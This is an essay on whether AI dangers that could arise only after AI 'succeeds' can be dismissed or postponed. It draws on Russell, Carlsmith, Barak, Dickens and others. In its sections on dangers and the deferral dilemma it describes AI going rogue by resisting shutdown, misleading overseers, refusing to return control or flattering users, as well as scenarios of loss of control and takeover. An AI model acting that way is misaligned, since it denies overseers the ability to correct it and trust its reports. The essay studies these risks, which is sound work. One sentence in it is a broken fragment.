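# Does a Danger That Arises Only After AI Succeeds Matter Beforehand?

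## What counts as success, and which risks are said to follow it

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of them deserve work now. Some set a danger aside by arguing that it could arise only once AI has succeeded. For example, nobody can use a powerful AI against an enemy until there is one that does what its user wants, and, the argument goes, nobody will let an AI think for them if it thinks badly. Some people conclude that such dangers are too remote to worry about, or that a later and better AI can deal with them. The strength of the argument depends on what "success" means, and writers on AI use the word for several quite different outcomes.

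Mathematics provided a good example in 2026. In June an international group of researchers asked what happens if an algorithm that no one fully understands produces a proof (Universiteit Leiden, *Leiden Declaration*, 2026). On 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued their own declaration (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, 2026). Tao explained that the signatories went ahead without a wider consultation because the matter was so urgent (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They complained that solving problems is only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight", and that mass-producing verdicts of true and false could ruin the conditions in which new ideas develop (quoted in Goedecke, *AI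 is breaking our proxies for expertise*, 2026).

Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic posted four pages announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was made with Anthropic's model Claude, and Alpöge published a formal proof of 17 million lines the same day. The formal proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a mathematician can know that the hypothesis is true without having followed the reasons why.

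One reply to the medallists' warning is that people can stop understanding the science AI produces only if AI succeeds. This reply doesn't dispute the loss but makes it conditional on AI's success, so the reply depends entirely on that condition. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a different answer in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He granted that AI would succeed but disputed the loss, arguing that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, as it does with the longest human proofs.

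### Three senses of success

*Capability success* means that AI reaches the power its builders aim for, whether or not anyone can control it. The usual target in this debate is *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* is making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and *alignment success* means that powerful AI reliably does what some person or group intends, even if that person is a tyrant. *Full success* is capability success and alignment success together. It needs a separate name because a company could have alignment success with the powerful systems it already runs but lose it while building the stronger ones it wants.

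If the person answering the medallists means capability success in mathematics alone, the answer gives little comfort, because AI has already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. If the person means superintelligence, the condition is still unmet, but then the claim that the danger arises only after success looks false, because mathematicians could lose control of mathematics to a system that could not run a hospital.

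If success means alignment, the answer becomes the claim that people will stop trying to understand only when AI reliably does what they want. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, give a reason to doubt this. They argue that AI tools appeal to scientists because they seem able to overcome human shortcomings, but that these tools can also leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. The result could be a science in which "we produce more but understand less". Their argument is about how tools and human limits interact, and they do not measure lost understanding. But if they are right, people can stop understanding long before the tools deserve their trust.

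Full success is the most demanding condition, and the most convenient one for anyone who wants to set the warning aside. On this reading, the medallists are worrying about a world in which AI is as powerful as its builders hoped and also does as it is told. But people often support the claim that the danger requires full success with evidence about capability alone. Such evidence can show that a danger requires very capable AI, but not that it also requires obedient AI.

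A *post-success risk* is a danger that supposedly arises only after a stated kind of success, and a *pre-success risk* is one that weaker or partly aligned systems can already bring about. Both labels depend on which kind of success is meant. For example, losing control to a misaligned superintelligence comes after capability success but, in the usual account, before alignment success.

### What it takes to solve the alignment problem

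In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows that alignment success can describe several different states of the world. He starts from two goals. The first, safety, means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AIs seek power in ways that nobody intended until they are the dominant actors on the planet. The second, benefits, means having access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. By his definition, people solve the alignment problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent AI agents (roughly, systems that make and carry out plans), and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

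Failure means failing on Safety, but people can escape it without solving the problem. They *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely get the main useful abilities out of them. They might still get the benefits in either case by other means, such as fast-running agents only somewhat better than humans, non-agentic AI, or enhanced human thinking. Carlsmith calls any outcome with both Safety and Benefits "victory", and Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure".

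Under this taxonomy, a danger said to come "after alignment" could arise even if the alignment problem is never solved. One of Carlsmith's examples of handling the problem is a superintelligence that people can safely use only for a limited set of tasks, such as mathematical research. In that world, mathematicians could lose touch with their subject entirely while the problem remained unsolved. Likewise, in a world that avoided the problem and relied on lesser systems, people could use those systems for bad ends.

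Carlsmith also deliberately keeps the definition of solving the alignment problem weak. Benefits requires only that some humans *could* realise the good things on offer, so the problem can count as solved even if a totalitarian regime has superintelligence and uses it mainly for ill. The definition also doesn't require "permanent safety", which would rule out loss of control for good, or even "near-term safety", which would rule it out for the first few decades or so. One actor may solve the problem when another's rogue AI is already loose, or may have too small a share of the world's power to stop more reckless rivals. So loss of control can follow one actor's success, even though it looks like the clearest case of a danger that precedes alignment success.

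Others have meant much more by a solution. What Carlsmith calls "complete alignment" would require superintelligent AIs that fully share the values we would endorse after unlimited reflection. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* says that a sufficiently general solution would hopefully also settle how to treat conscious machines, since a system that promoted our values would look after them too. If a solution means this much, misuse after alignment success is nearly a contradiction, provided "our" values are not the tyrant's. Under Carlsmith's weaker definition, there is no contradiction. Carlsmith doubts that the main benefits require complete alignment, and would keep AIs *corrigible*, meaning that they let their operators correct them, change their goals or shut them down.

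I suspect is not available here; the two camps can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a danger is "post-alignment".

### Russell's question

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did much to encourage the habit of asking what comes after success. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he traces it to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, where an aspiring literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question dismays the panelists, who are more interested in combat than in truth. Russell thought one could ask the leading figures in AI something similar, "What if you succeed?"

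In 1995 Russell and Peter Norvig closed the first edition of their AI textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which described possible good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell remembered the picture in 1994 as "fairly balanced". By the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be bad, though most of them were outside the field. By 2013 Russell had decided that what happens if AI succeeds was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and he told an audience at a London art museum that success would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

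*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the fullest short version of the argument, but it uses two senses of success without marking the change. It begins with the goal of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans can. Reaching that goal is capability success, and Russell attaches to it the danger Alan Turing named in 1951, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Later, Russell supposes for the sake of argument that researchers have overcome the obstacles both to building capable AI and to keeping it beneficial, which is close to full success. He asks whether we are "then home free" and answers "Not necessarily", because a "Dr. Evil" might still deploy a badly designed system, and because people might let machines run everything and grow feeble.

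Russell argues that abilities differ so much from one kind of thinking to another that there will be "no single moment" at which AI exceeds human intelligence. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program is the other way round. This makes it harder to say what comes "after" success. If capability success arrives piecemeal, a danger tied to one ability can arrive with that ability, years before the others.

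### The dangers and their supposed conditions

Most of the debate concerns three dangers. One is *loss of control* to a misaligned AI, which this report defines as Carlsmith does. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power that neither its user nor its designer intended it to seek, for example by resisting shutdown or misleading its overseers. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs dominate and humans are sidelined or dead. Power that humans hand over voluntarily does not count, although it can make later rogue behaviour more effective.

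*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause serious harm or seize power. It differs from loss of control in the intention behind the act, though the harm may look the same. An AI put in command of a dictator's army is not going rogue if it invades a neighbour as he wants, but it is if it then refuses to give the army back.

*Comprehension loss* means people ceasing to understand the systems, knowledge or decisions they depend on because AI handles them. The definition specifies AI because people have always relied on things they do not fully understand. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that millions have taken for over seventy years although its mechanism is still not fully understood. But humans found it through a long chain of their own experiments. Carter worries about scientific knowledge that AI produces in concepts that do not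 correspond to ours. He separates this from the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a neural network, and either problem could be solved without solving the other.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse present a sceptic's argument that many challenges will arise only after superintelligence and can wait for an aligned superintelligence to solve them. One of their replies is that humans could use AI of some intermediate capability to take complete control of a country or an AI company.

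| Danger | Success it supposedly needs | Who holds this |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to a misaligned AI | Capability success, with alignment failing | Russell; Carlsmith |
| Misuse for cybercrime, surveillance or disinformation | None beyond the AI of 2022 | Russell |
| Misuse to seize a country or company | Intermediate capability, with AI that assists the plotters | Forethought |
| Comprehension loss among scientists using AI tools | None beyond ordinary research tools | Messeri and Crockett |
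| Comprehension loss from discoveries humans cannot follow | Capability success in scientific research | Carter |
| Comprehension loss about choices AI makes for people | Very advanced AI, even if nobody loses control of it | Carlsmith |
| Many challenges other than alignment | Superintelligence | The sceptic whom Forethought answers |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from putting different events under one name. "Comprehension loss" covers both a scientist who overestimates her understanding of a result and a civilisation that cannot follow its own government's decisions, and there is no reason the two should require the same kind of AI. The wording of the claims also matters. Carlsmith thinks AI choices may become hard to understand *even if* efforts to prevent rogue behaviour go well, which does not imply that this would happen *only if* they go well.

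### Coming later, requiring and causing

Saying that a danger arises only after a given kind of success can mean that the danger happens later than the success, that it requires the success, or that the success causes it. People switch between these claims, though each can be true without the others.

A claim that a danger comes after success is about timing, and doesn't imply that the success caused the danger. In Russell's essay, Dr. Evil appears after the control problem has been solved, but his machine is a badly designed one that escapes human purposes. This danger requires powerful AI but doesn't depend on anyone having succeeded at alignment. If the alignment work had failed, he could have done the same thing sooner.

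To say that D requires S is to say that without S there is no D. This is the claim that someone who dismisses a danger needs, and it has a consequence in probability:

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S)

A danger that arises only after success can be no more likely than success itself. Suppose, for illustration, that capability success has a probability of 0.8 and full success 0.4. Then a danger that requires only capability success has a probability of at most 0.8, and one that requires full success has a probability of at most 0.4. Someone who switches from the first sense of success to the second halves the danger's maximum probability without learning anything about the danger.

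If S causes D, success makes the danger more likely than it would otherwise be. Success can cause a danger that could also arise without it. Better AI may well bring more cybercrime, though Russell could already list cybercrime among the misuses of much weaker systems. A danger can also require success without success causing it in any strong sense. An obedient AI army may be indispensable to a certain kind of coup, but the coup would still need someone who wants to carry it out. Success can also make a danger less likely. Carter wants AI systems designed specifically to explain discoveries to human researchers, and if those work, a more capable AI might help people understand more.

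Most of these dangers come in degrees, so anyone who claims that a danger requires a given level of AI also has to specify how much of the danger they mean. It may be that only superintelligence could put all of science beyond human understanding, but that a far less capable system could put algebraic geometry beyond it.

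## The argument for dismissing or postponing a risk that needs success first

People who argue that a danger D requires a success S go on to conclude that D will not happen, that D does not matter, or that addressing D can wait. Each conclusion needs a different premise beyond the requirement itself.

To conclude that D will not happen, a person has to add the premise that S will not happen. To conclude that D does not matter, they have to add a claim about value, such as that D would do little harm. To conclude that D can wait, they have to add that people will have the means and the time to deal with D after S, and that starting earlier would gain them little. It is easy to slide from one conclusion to another, but the added premises can conflict. For example, someone who thinks that superintelligence will never arrive cannot consistently leave problems for it to solve.

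### Concluding that the danger will not happen

Only people who have married can divorce, and nobody infers from this that divorce does not happen. The inference becomes valid with a second premise:

- D happens only if S happens.
- S will not happen.
- Therefore D will not happen.

The second line does all the work. Few people would assert it with certainty, though, so the version with probabilities matters more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that success has a probability of 0.7 and that the danger has a probability of 0.2 if success comes:

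P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S) = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

If the probability that AI succeeds, P(S), is 0.7, and the probability of the danger D given success is 0.2, then the probability of D is 0.14, or about one in seven. To bring it down to 0.01 by doubting success alone, P(S) must fall to 0.05, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Ordinary scepticism about AI doesn't lower P(S) that much. Halving P(S) to 0.35 still leaves a 7% chance of D.

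One could also lower the chance of D given success, which would have to be about 0.014 if P(S) stays at 0.7. Defending that figure requires an argument about D itself, for example that would-be dictators will not get hold of the best systems, and the fact that D requires success does not support such an argument.

What happens in the other 95% of futures also matters. If S is capability success, AI stalls in most of them and life goes on much as before. If S is full success, they also include every future in which people build superintelligence and lose control of it. Someone who dismisses misuse because alignment will probably fail may be right about misuse, but still has reason to worry about AI.

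### Who has thought success remote

Many well-informed people have held that capability success is impossible or very far off. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) collects examples. A report from AI100, an organisation that studies the long-term course of AI, stated that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell complained that the AI100 report gave no argument or evidence for its claim, and he suspected that its authors were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

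*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons not to worry about superintelligence, names two groups of skeptics. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence will not happen, perhaps because intelligence has a ceiling near the human level or because brains do something that computers cannot. "When-skeptics" think it is very far away, perhaps because training data will run out. The catalogue cites a 2022 poll of 97 AI researchers, in which 22% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) would never come, and another 34% said it would not come within fifty years. So a small majority of this small sample did not expect even AGI within fifty years, and superintelligence would be considerably more capable than AGI.

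Some people who dismiss or postpone the risk are also trying to build the AI that would pose it. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a 2020 interview, Russell described researchers who believe both that their field will achieve superintelligent AI and that such AI is impossible or centuries away. He compared them to a leading cancer researcher, in charge of billions in funding, who announces that nobody will ever cure cancer. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that the two beliefs might be reconciled if these researchers expect very useful but limited tools. Russell answered that a tool that could really read and understand one textbook could read all the others "before lunch", so the useful tools would already be most of the way to general intelligence.

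The best-known version of this complaint is in Russell's *Human Compatible*. He imagines a bus driver, with all of humanity on board, who admits to driving as hard as possible towards a cliff but asks the passengers to trust that the bus will run out of fuel first. The reassurance is odd because the driver is the one pressing the accelerator, and the passengers are safe only if the driver fails at what they are trying to do.

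The image doesn't show that the fuel will last, and Russell wrote in the same passage that success was not certain and that he thought it quite unlikely within a few years. The image also assumes that the road ends at a cliff or, in the terms used above, that P(D given S) is close to 1. That is roughly Russell's view of superintelligence built in the usual way. For misuse or comprehension loss, a fairer picture might be a road with a dangerous bend, where the driver's answer would be just as poor but the passengers would have more reason to discuss steering.

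Russell supports the image with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist alive, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. One case is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong in this way, and Russell presumably chose it because it is so striking, but it does show that an expert's claim that something will never happen can be undermined within a day.

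### What 2026 does to the premise

AI progress in 2026 has made it much harder to believe that capability success is remote. One position in the *Taxonomy* is that some ingredient of human thought, such as creativity, is too mysterious for anyone to build. But if a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, without mathematical creativity, it is difficult to say what mathematical creativity is. Even in February 2025, before this progress, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system in mid-2030, according to Forethought.

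Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not make an AI superintelligent, and mathematics may be an unusually easy field for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and less where they need slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. A sceptic can still say that the remaining progress will take decades. But in the example above, dismissing D requires P(S) to be about 0.05, and it is hard to see what could now justify so much confidence in failure.

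The probability of full success is the chance of capability success multiplied by the chance that alignment succeeds given that capability. The mathematical results of 2026 raise the first number but do little for the second, and may even lower it if progress is so fast that alignment researchers have less time. So someone could accept everything that happened in 2026 and still think full success improbable, but only if they were pessimistic about alignment.

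### How low the probability has to go

The figure of one in a hundred was arbitrary. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people may leave it out of their plans. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already doing.

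Price argues that wrongly setting aside a threat to the species would be a far worse mistake than wrongly taking one seriously. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out not to be, because missing a real heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. So the two sides of the debate do not carry the same burden of proof, and Price thinks that anyone who calls this unfair has misunderstood risk management.

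Price uses commercial aviation to set a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. There are about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. By comparison, NASA's managers told the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual chance nearer one in 100.

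Under the aviation standard, dismissing D in the earlier example because P(S) is low looks hopeless. If D has a 0.2 chance of following success, the chance of success must be no more than one in two million to keep the chance of D at or below one in ten million. Neither Ng's remark about Mars nor any when-skeptic's forecast implies a chance of success nearly that low.

The standard is open to objection. An airline runs its risk again with every flight, and it's not obvious what the equivalent of one flight would be for superintelligence. The standard also gives different answers for different dangers. People could reasonably ignore a small chance that mathematicians will stop understanding algebraic geometry, even if it would be reckless to ignore the same chance that a group will use AI to seize permanent control of the world, which anyone would call a catastrophe. And a low bar for taking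 a risk seriously does not settle how much money or time to spend on it.

A low bar for taking risks seriously also raises the problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*: if tiny probabilities of enormous losses count, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough loss. Price grants that this is a reasonable point and that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. But he thinks it is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. The 0.14 in the example here is not tiny either.

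### What it would take to rule a danger out

A determined fizzler might say that P(S) is not low but zero, because superintelligence is impossible. This doesn't make P(D) zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe X, the result is really the probability of X given that the expert's argument is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

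P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

If an argument concludes that X is impossible, then P(X given A) is zero, where A means that the argument is sound. But the argument may contain a mistake, so the probability of X still includes the second term of the sum, P(X given not A) times P(not A).

Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a large database of biomedical papers, that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers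 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Papers can also contain serious errors and never be retracted.

The same calculation applies to superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof of impossibility has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, P(D) returns to its earlier value of 0.14. Then P(D) is 0.014 overall. To reach Price's one in ten million, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. It would be generous to trust any argument about the limits of future technology that much, and Rutherford knew far more about atoms than anyone knows about the limits of intelligence.

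Ord and colleagues think a second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If each argument has a one in ten chance of failing, two independent ones will both fail one time in a hundred. On the figures above, it would take seven such arguments to get D below one in ten million. The arguments would have to be independent, but the usual reasons for doubting superintelligence are not. For instance, if the brain relies on something that computers cannot copy, that would also explain why existing methods will level off, so a person who is wrong about the first claim is more likely to be wrong about the second.

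A reader of the *Taxonomy* made a similar calculation in the sceptics' favour. If each of around fifty counterarguments has only a 1% chance of being true, there is about a 39.5% chance that at least one is true. The calculation again assumes that the arguments are independent, and also that any one of them would be sufficient on its own. Even if we accept all this, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is true, so the calculation doesn't rule out the risk.

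### Concluding that the danger does not matter

Other people accept that D may happen but are unconcerned, because it can happen only if AI succeeds. They seem to regard it as a nice problem to have. This could mean that D itself would be minor, which can be debated case by case. More often it seems to mean that the benefits of success would be too great for D to outweigh.

Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that D does not matter. Suppose success is worth 100 without D and 40 with it. Success is worth having either way, but D removes 60 of its value, so a 0.2 chance of D means an expected loss of 12. Raising the value of success without D to 1,000, while success with D stays at 40, increases the expected loss to 192.

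Russell met a version of this argument in public debate about AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, complained that gloomy predictions ignored the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent, and Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. Russell replied that the benefits depend on dealing with the risks, and gave nuclear power as an example. After Chernobyl, several countries gave up nuclear power or planned to, and from 1991 to 2010 the world added capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the accident. Chernobyl was an accident in the use of a technology that already worked, which is close to what people mean by a post-success risk.

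One may also argue that D matters less than loss of control. That may well be true, but a less important risk can still deserve work. Its lower priority alone doesn't show that nobody should work on D now, but those who favour deferral have a further reason.

### Concluding that the danger can wait

*Deferral*, or punting, means leaving a problem until more capable, aligned AI can help solve it. Unlike the fizzler, someone who favours deferral expects AI to succeed and relies on that success. In Forethought's paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse present the case for deferral as a dilemma before answering it. Many of the challenges they describe will arise only after superintelligence. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and the other challenges become irrelevant. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. On this argument, only alignment needs work beforehand.

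They trace the dilemma to a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that the future is "all-or-nothing" and turns on alignment alone. Written out in full, with the second and seventh premises supplied because the argument doesn't work without them, it runs:

1. D arises only after superintelligence. *(Contested.)*
2. The arrival of superintelligence is an event that people can recognise, and it leaves them time to use the AI before D does its damage. *(Contested.)*
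3. Superintelligence will be either misaligned or aligned. *(Contested.)*
4. If it is misaligned, it will take over. *(Contested.)*
5. After a takeover, D no longer matters. *(Hardly contested, at least for misuse and comprehension loss.)*
6. If it is aligned, people will use it to solve D. *(Contested.)*
7. Work done before superintelligence would make little difference to how well they solve it. *(Contested.)*
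8. Therefore only alignment needs work now.

The argument for postponing is better than the arguments for dismissal. It does not require claiming that D is unlikely or unimportant, so Price's low bar is not a direct objection to it. One can take a danger very seriously and still think that next decade's tools will deal with it better than today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is sometimes right, and their exceptions rest largely on denying the first and seventh premises.

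But the argument depends on all six of its contested premises. If each were independently 80% likely to be true, the probability that all six were true would be only about 26%. If any of them were false, the conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the dilemma would not have shown it. People who doubt that AI will destroy humanity often make this objection to long arguments for doom, and it applies equally to a long argument for waiting.

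Some people do hold this view. *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (EA, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), calls for time and money to move to AI safety. It also calls for AI labour to solve the alignment problem, because human labour seems unlikely to do so soon. This goes further than the dilemma, which leaves alignment for people to work on now. The plan depends on having capable AI for a while before anything goes badly wrong.

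### Whether success is an event

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that there will be any such interval. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he considers a plan in which a company builds an AI that is superhuman at AI research, has it solve alignment, and only then deploys safe AGI. He expected AI to reach "AGI level" in its technical abilities within two to four years, but he objects that there will be no discrete "AGI moment" and so no buffer between the first step of the plan and the last.

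Barak gives several reasons. AI systems become good at some things long before others. Industries differ in how many errors they can tolerate and how heavily they are regulated, so they will adopt AI at different speeds. Many companies in many countries are also building and deploying AI at the same time, so no single company can hold the others at the first step. Barak suspects that people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, just as economists declare recessions after they have begun. He thinks that by the time there is a truly superhuman safety researcher, AI will already be deeply embedded in society, including in uses that could do enormous harm.

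Barak was writing about deferring alignment, not misuse or comprehension loss, but the second premise of the dilemma requires the same buffer. If AI spreads through armies and ministries while it is still improving, there may be no date when people can say that superintelligence has arrived and start on the problems they postponed until then. The commenter who disagreed with a passage in the essay *The problem* made the related point that if AIs about as good as humans at a broad range of skills exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the latter will arrive in a world very different from ours. In that case, whatever D is, people will have had those years to bring it about or prepare for it.

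Solutions also take time to spread. Barak's example is MD5, a formula that software uses to check that nobody has tampered with a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020, long after replacements had been found.

Someone who favours deferral can reply that if the danger comes gradually, so does the help. They don't need a date for superintelligence, only an AI good enough for the problem at hand, and a system well short of superintelligence might be able to spot a bioweapons plot or explain a proof. This seems to me to repair the argument, but it also changes it considerably. They must now bet, separately for each problem, that people will be using an AI that can help with it before there is an AI that can cause it, whereas waiting for superintelligence was one bet that covered every problem.

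### Aligned, misaligned or something in between

The third premise is that superintelligence will be either misaligned or aligned, and the fourth is that a misaligned superintelligence takes over. The dilemma works only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises, and on either of two meanings, one premise needs an argument. If the word means "not perfectly aligned", the third premise is a truth of logic, but the fourth looks false, because a system can be imperfectly aligned without taking over. If it means "bad enough to take over", the fourth premise holds, but the third is no longer a truth of logic.

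Carlsmith's taxonomy includes futures that fit neither case because people avoid the alignment problem or merely handle it. In those futures, the other dangers still matter because people have not lost control, but they also don't have a superintelligence that can safely take on every remaining problem.

Alignment can also be partial within a single system. Barak describes the aim as compliance with a specification to any required number of "nines", and says nobody knows how to achieve this yet. He compares it with commercial aviation, where, after decades of work, about 99.99999% of flights have no fatal accident. A system that followed its instructions 99.9% of the time and took a million important actions a day would go wrong a thousand times a day, perhaps without trying to take over, and its users would be unwise to give it their hardest problems. A system might also obey every instruction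 but flatter the person giving them. It would then be very useful to someone carrying out a coup, but would give poor advice on whether to attempt it.

Barak rejects the fourth premise even for serious misalignment. He thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and that even a maximally evil one need not mean doom. Few people who worry about loss of control would agree, but the dilemma has a problem even if he is wrong, as long as some futures lie between takeover and full alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover has a probability of 0.3, full alignment 0.4 and something in between 0.3. Suppose also that the dilemma is right about takeover and full alignment, so that D matters only in the futures in between. If D has a 0.2 chance of arising there, its overall probability is 0.06, and work on it beforehand could help in all the futures where it arises.

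A defender might answer that the middle is unstable, because a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals will either let people correct it and end up aligned, or resist correction and end up in control. That may be true of a single system far more capable than everything around it. It is less convincing for many systems of similar ability with different owners and faults, since each could check the others. Even an unstable middle could last for years, long enough for someone to misuse an AI that mostly does what they ask.

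## Would an aligned superintelligence solve the remaining problems?

Even after full success, the case for deferral depends on the premise that people will use their aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems. The essayist Michael Dickens rejects that premise in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026). His list of remaining problems, which he calls incomplete, includes misuse, permanent mass unemployment, AI-enabled coups, the treatment of animals and of AI systems themselves, and moral error. He argues that a single unsolved problem could make the future catastrophically bad.

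The word "post" is slightly misleading. Dickens had called these "non-alignment problems" in a draft, and a reader complained that the new name seemed to place them after alignment. He answered that they come after it only in the sense that, if people get superintelligence wrong, misalignment would kill them first. The label therefore doesn't imply that misuse or unemployment can arise only after somebody solves alignment.

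### The reply that alignment covers everything

One reader of the post thought the whole list was a single problem. An AI fully aligned with you does what you would want if you knew all the facts and had thought them through. If you care about animals, it acts on that. If you would hate to see people out of work, it finds them work, and if you dislike one person holding all the power, it arranges power in the way you would find fairest. The reader admitted that this is basically true by definition. The remaining problem is whose values the AI serves, which the reader compared to getting your candidate elected president, with far more at stake. That problem is very difficult, but understanding it doesn't require a philosophical breakthrough.

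AI companies are more likely to build an obedient AI than one that acts on anybody's considered values, so the argument has to explain how the first would lead to the second. The reader's explanation was competition. A corrigible AI has to check with its owner and has fewer options, so it would lose a conflict with an AI that acts freely on its owner's values. If an owner asked a corrigible AI how to win, it would advise building an incorrigible successor and putting that in charge. If one such AI is far ahead, it takes over and prevents others from arising. If several are about equally strong, they agree to a "value handshake", a bargain to pursue a compromise between their owners' values. Either way, the world ends up under something that behaves like a single AI.

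The route is less certain than the tautology. An owner whose AI is too far ahead for anyone to challenge has no competitive reason to give up the power to correct it. Owners with rivals would be taking an enormous gamble by giving up that power, since any mistake in the successor's values would be permanent. They might prefer to agree that none of them will give it up.

In comments on a companion post, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens distinguishes two meanings of alignment. An aligned AI could be one that works out ethics and then behaves ethically, or one that does what people want. He thinks nearly everyone in the field is working on the second kind, which would not solve the problems on his list because people often don't want the solution. His example is factory farming, which continues even though, by his account, moral philosophers almost unanimously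 consider it wrong. The reader's definition falls between these two meanings. What people would want after long reflection may be better than what they ask for now, but nobody knows by how much.

Dickens found the reader's steps reasonable but objected to the ending. He thinks there is "basically zero chance" that good people would win a struggle over superintelligence, because power-hungry people win such struggles. He conceded he had missed that being a good person and then acquiring absolute power would solve every problem on his list at once, but he doesn't consider it a viable plan. He offers no evidence for "basically zero", but he doesn't need a figure that low. If decent people had an even chance, half of the futures in which alignment succeeded would still go badly.

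The reader agreed that the struggle might be hard enough to require a pause in AI development. If everything depends on who is present when somebody switches the AI on, people can't defer that question to the AI and have to settle it beforehand.

### Dickens's fork

Dickens's main argument against waiting starts from the premise that anyone who builds an aligned superintelligence must choose between locking in its values and making it corrigible.

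If a superintelligence's values are locked in, nobody can correct a moral mistake in them later. Its builders would therefore have to settle every question of moral philosophy beforehand, such as how much animals matter and whether an AI can be wronged. They might try to lock in a procedure instead of a set of answers. Dickens suggests that the best option may be something like *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, but he complains that no AI developer is working on how to implement it. The procedure would also have to be right the first time, including in whose wishes it counts.

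If the AI is corrigible, people can take their time and hold what philosophers call a long reflection, a period in which humanity, with help from a superintelligent assistant, works out what is good before doing anything irreversible. But a corrigible AI obeys whoever controls it, so the first person to get hold of it could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would end that person's monopoly but let bad actors do enormous harm. Dickens expects that, on the current path, a small group of company or government leaders would have dictatorial control. He concludes that people must deal with misuse and the concentration of power before they build a corrigible superintelligence, and must also have some impartial form of government that can stop anyone from taking control of the reflection.

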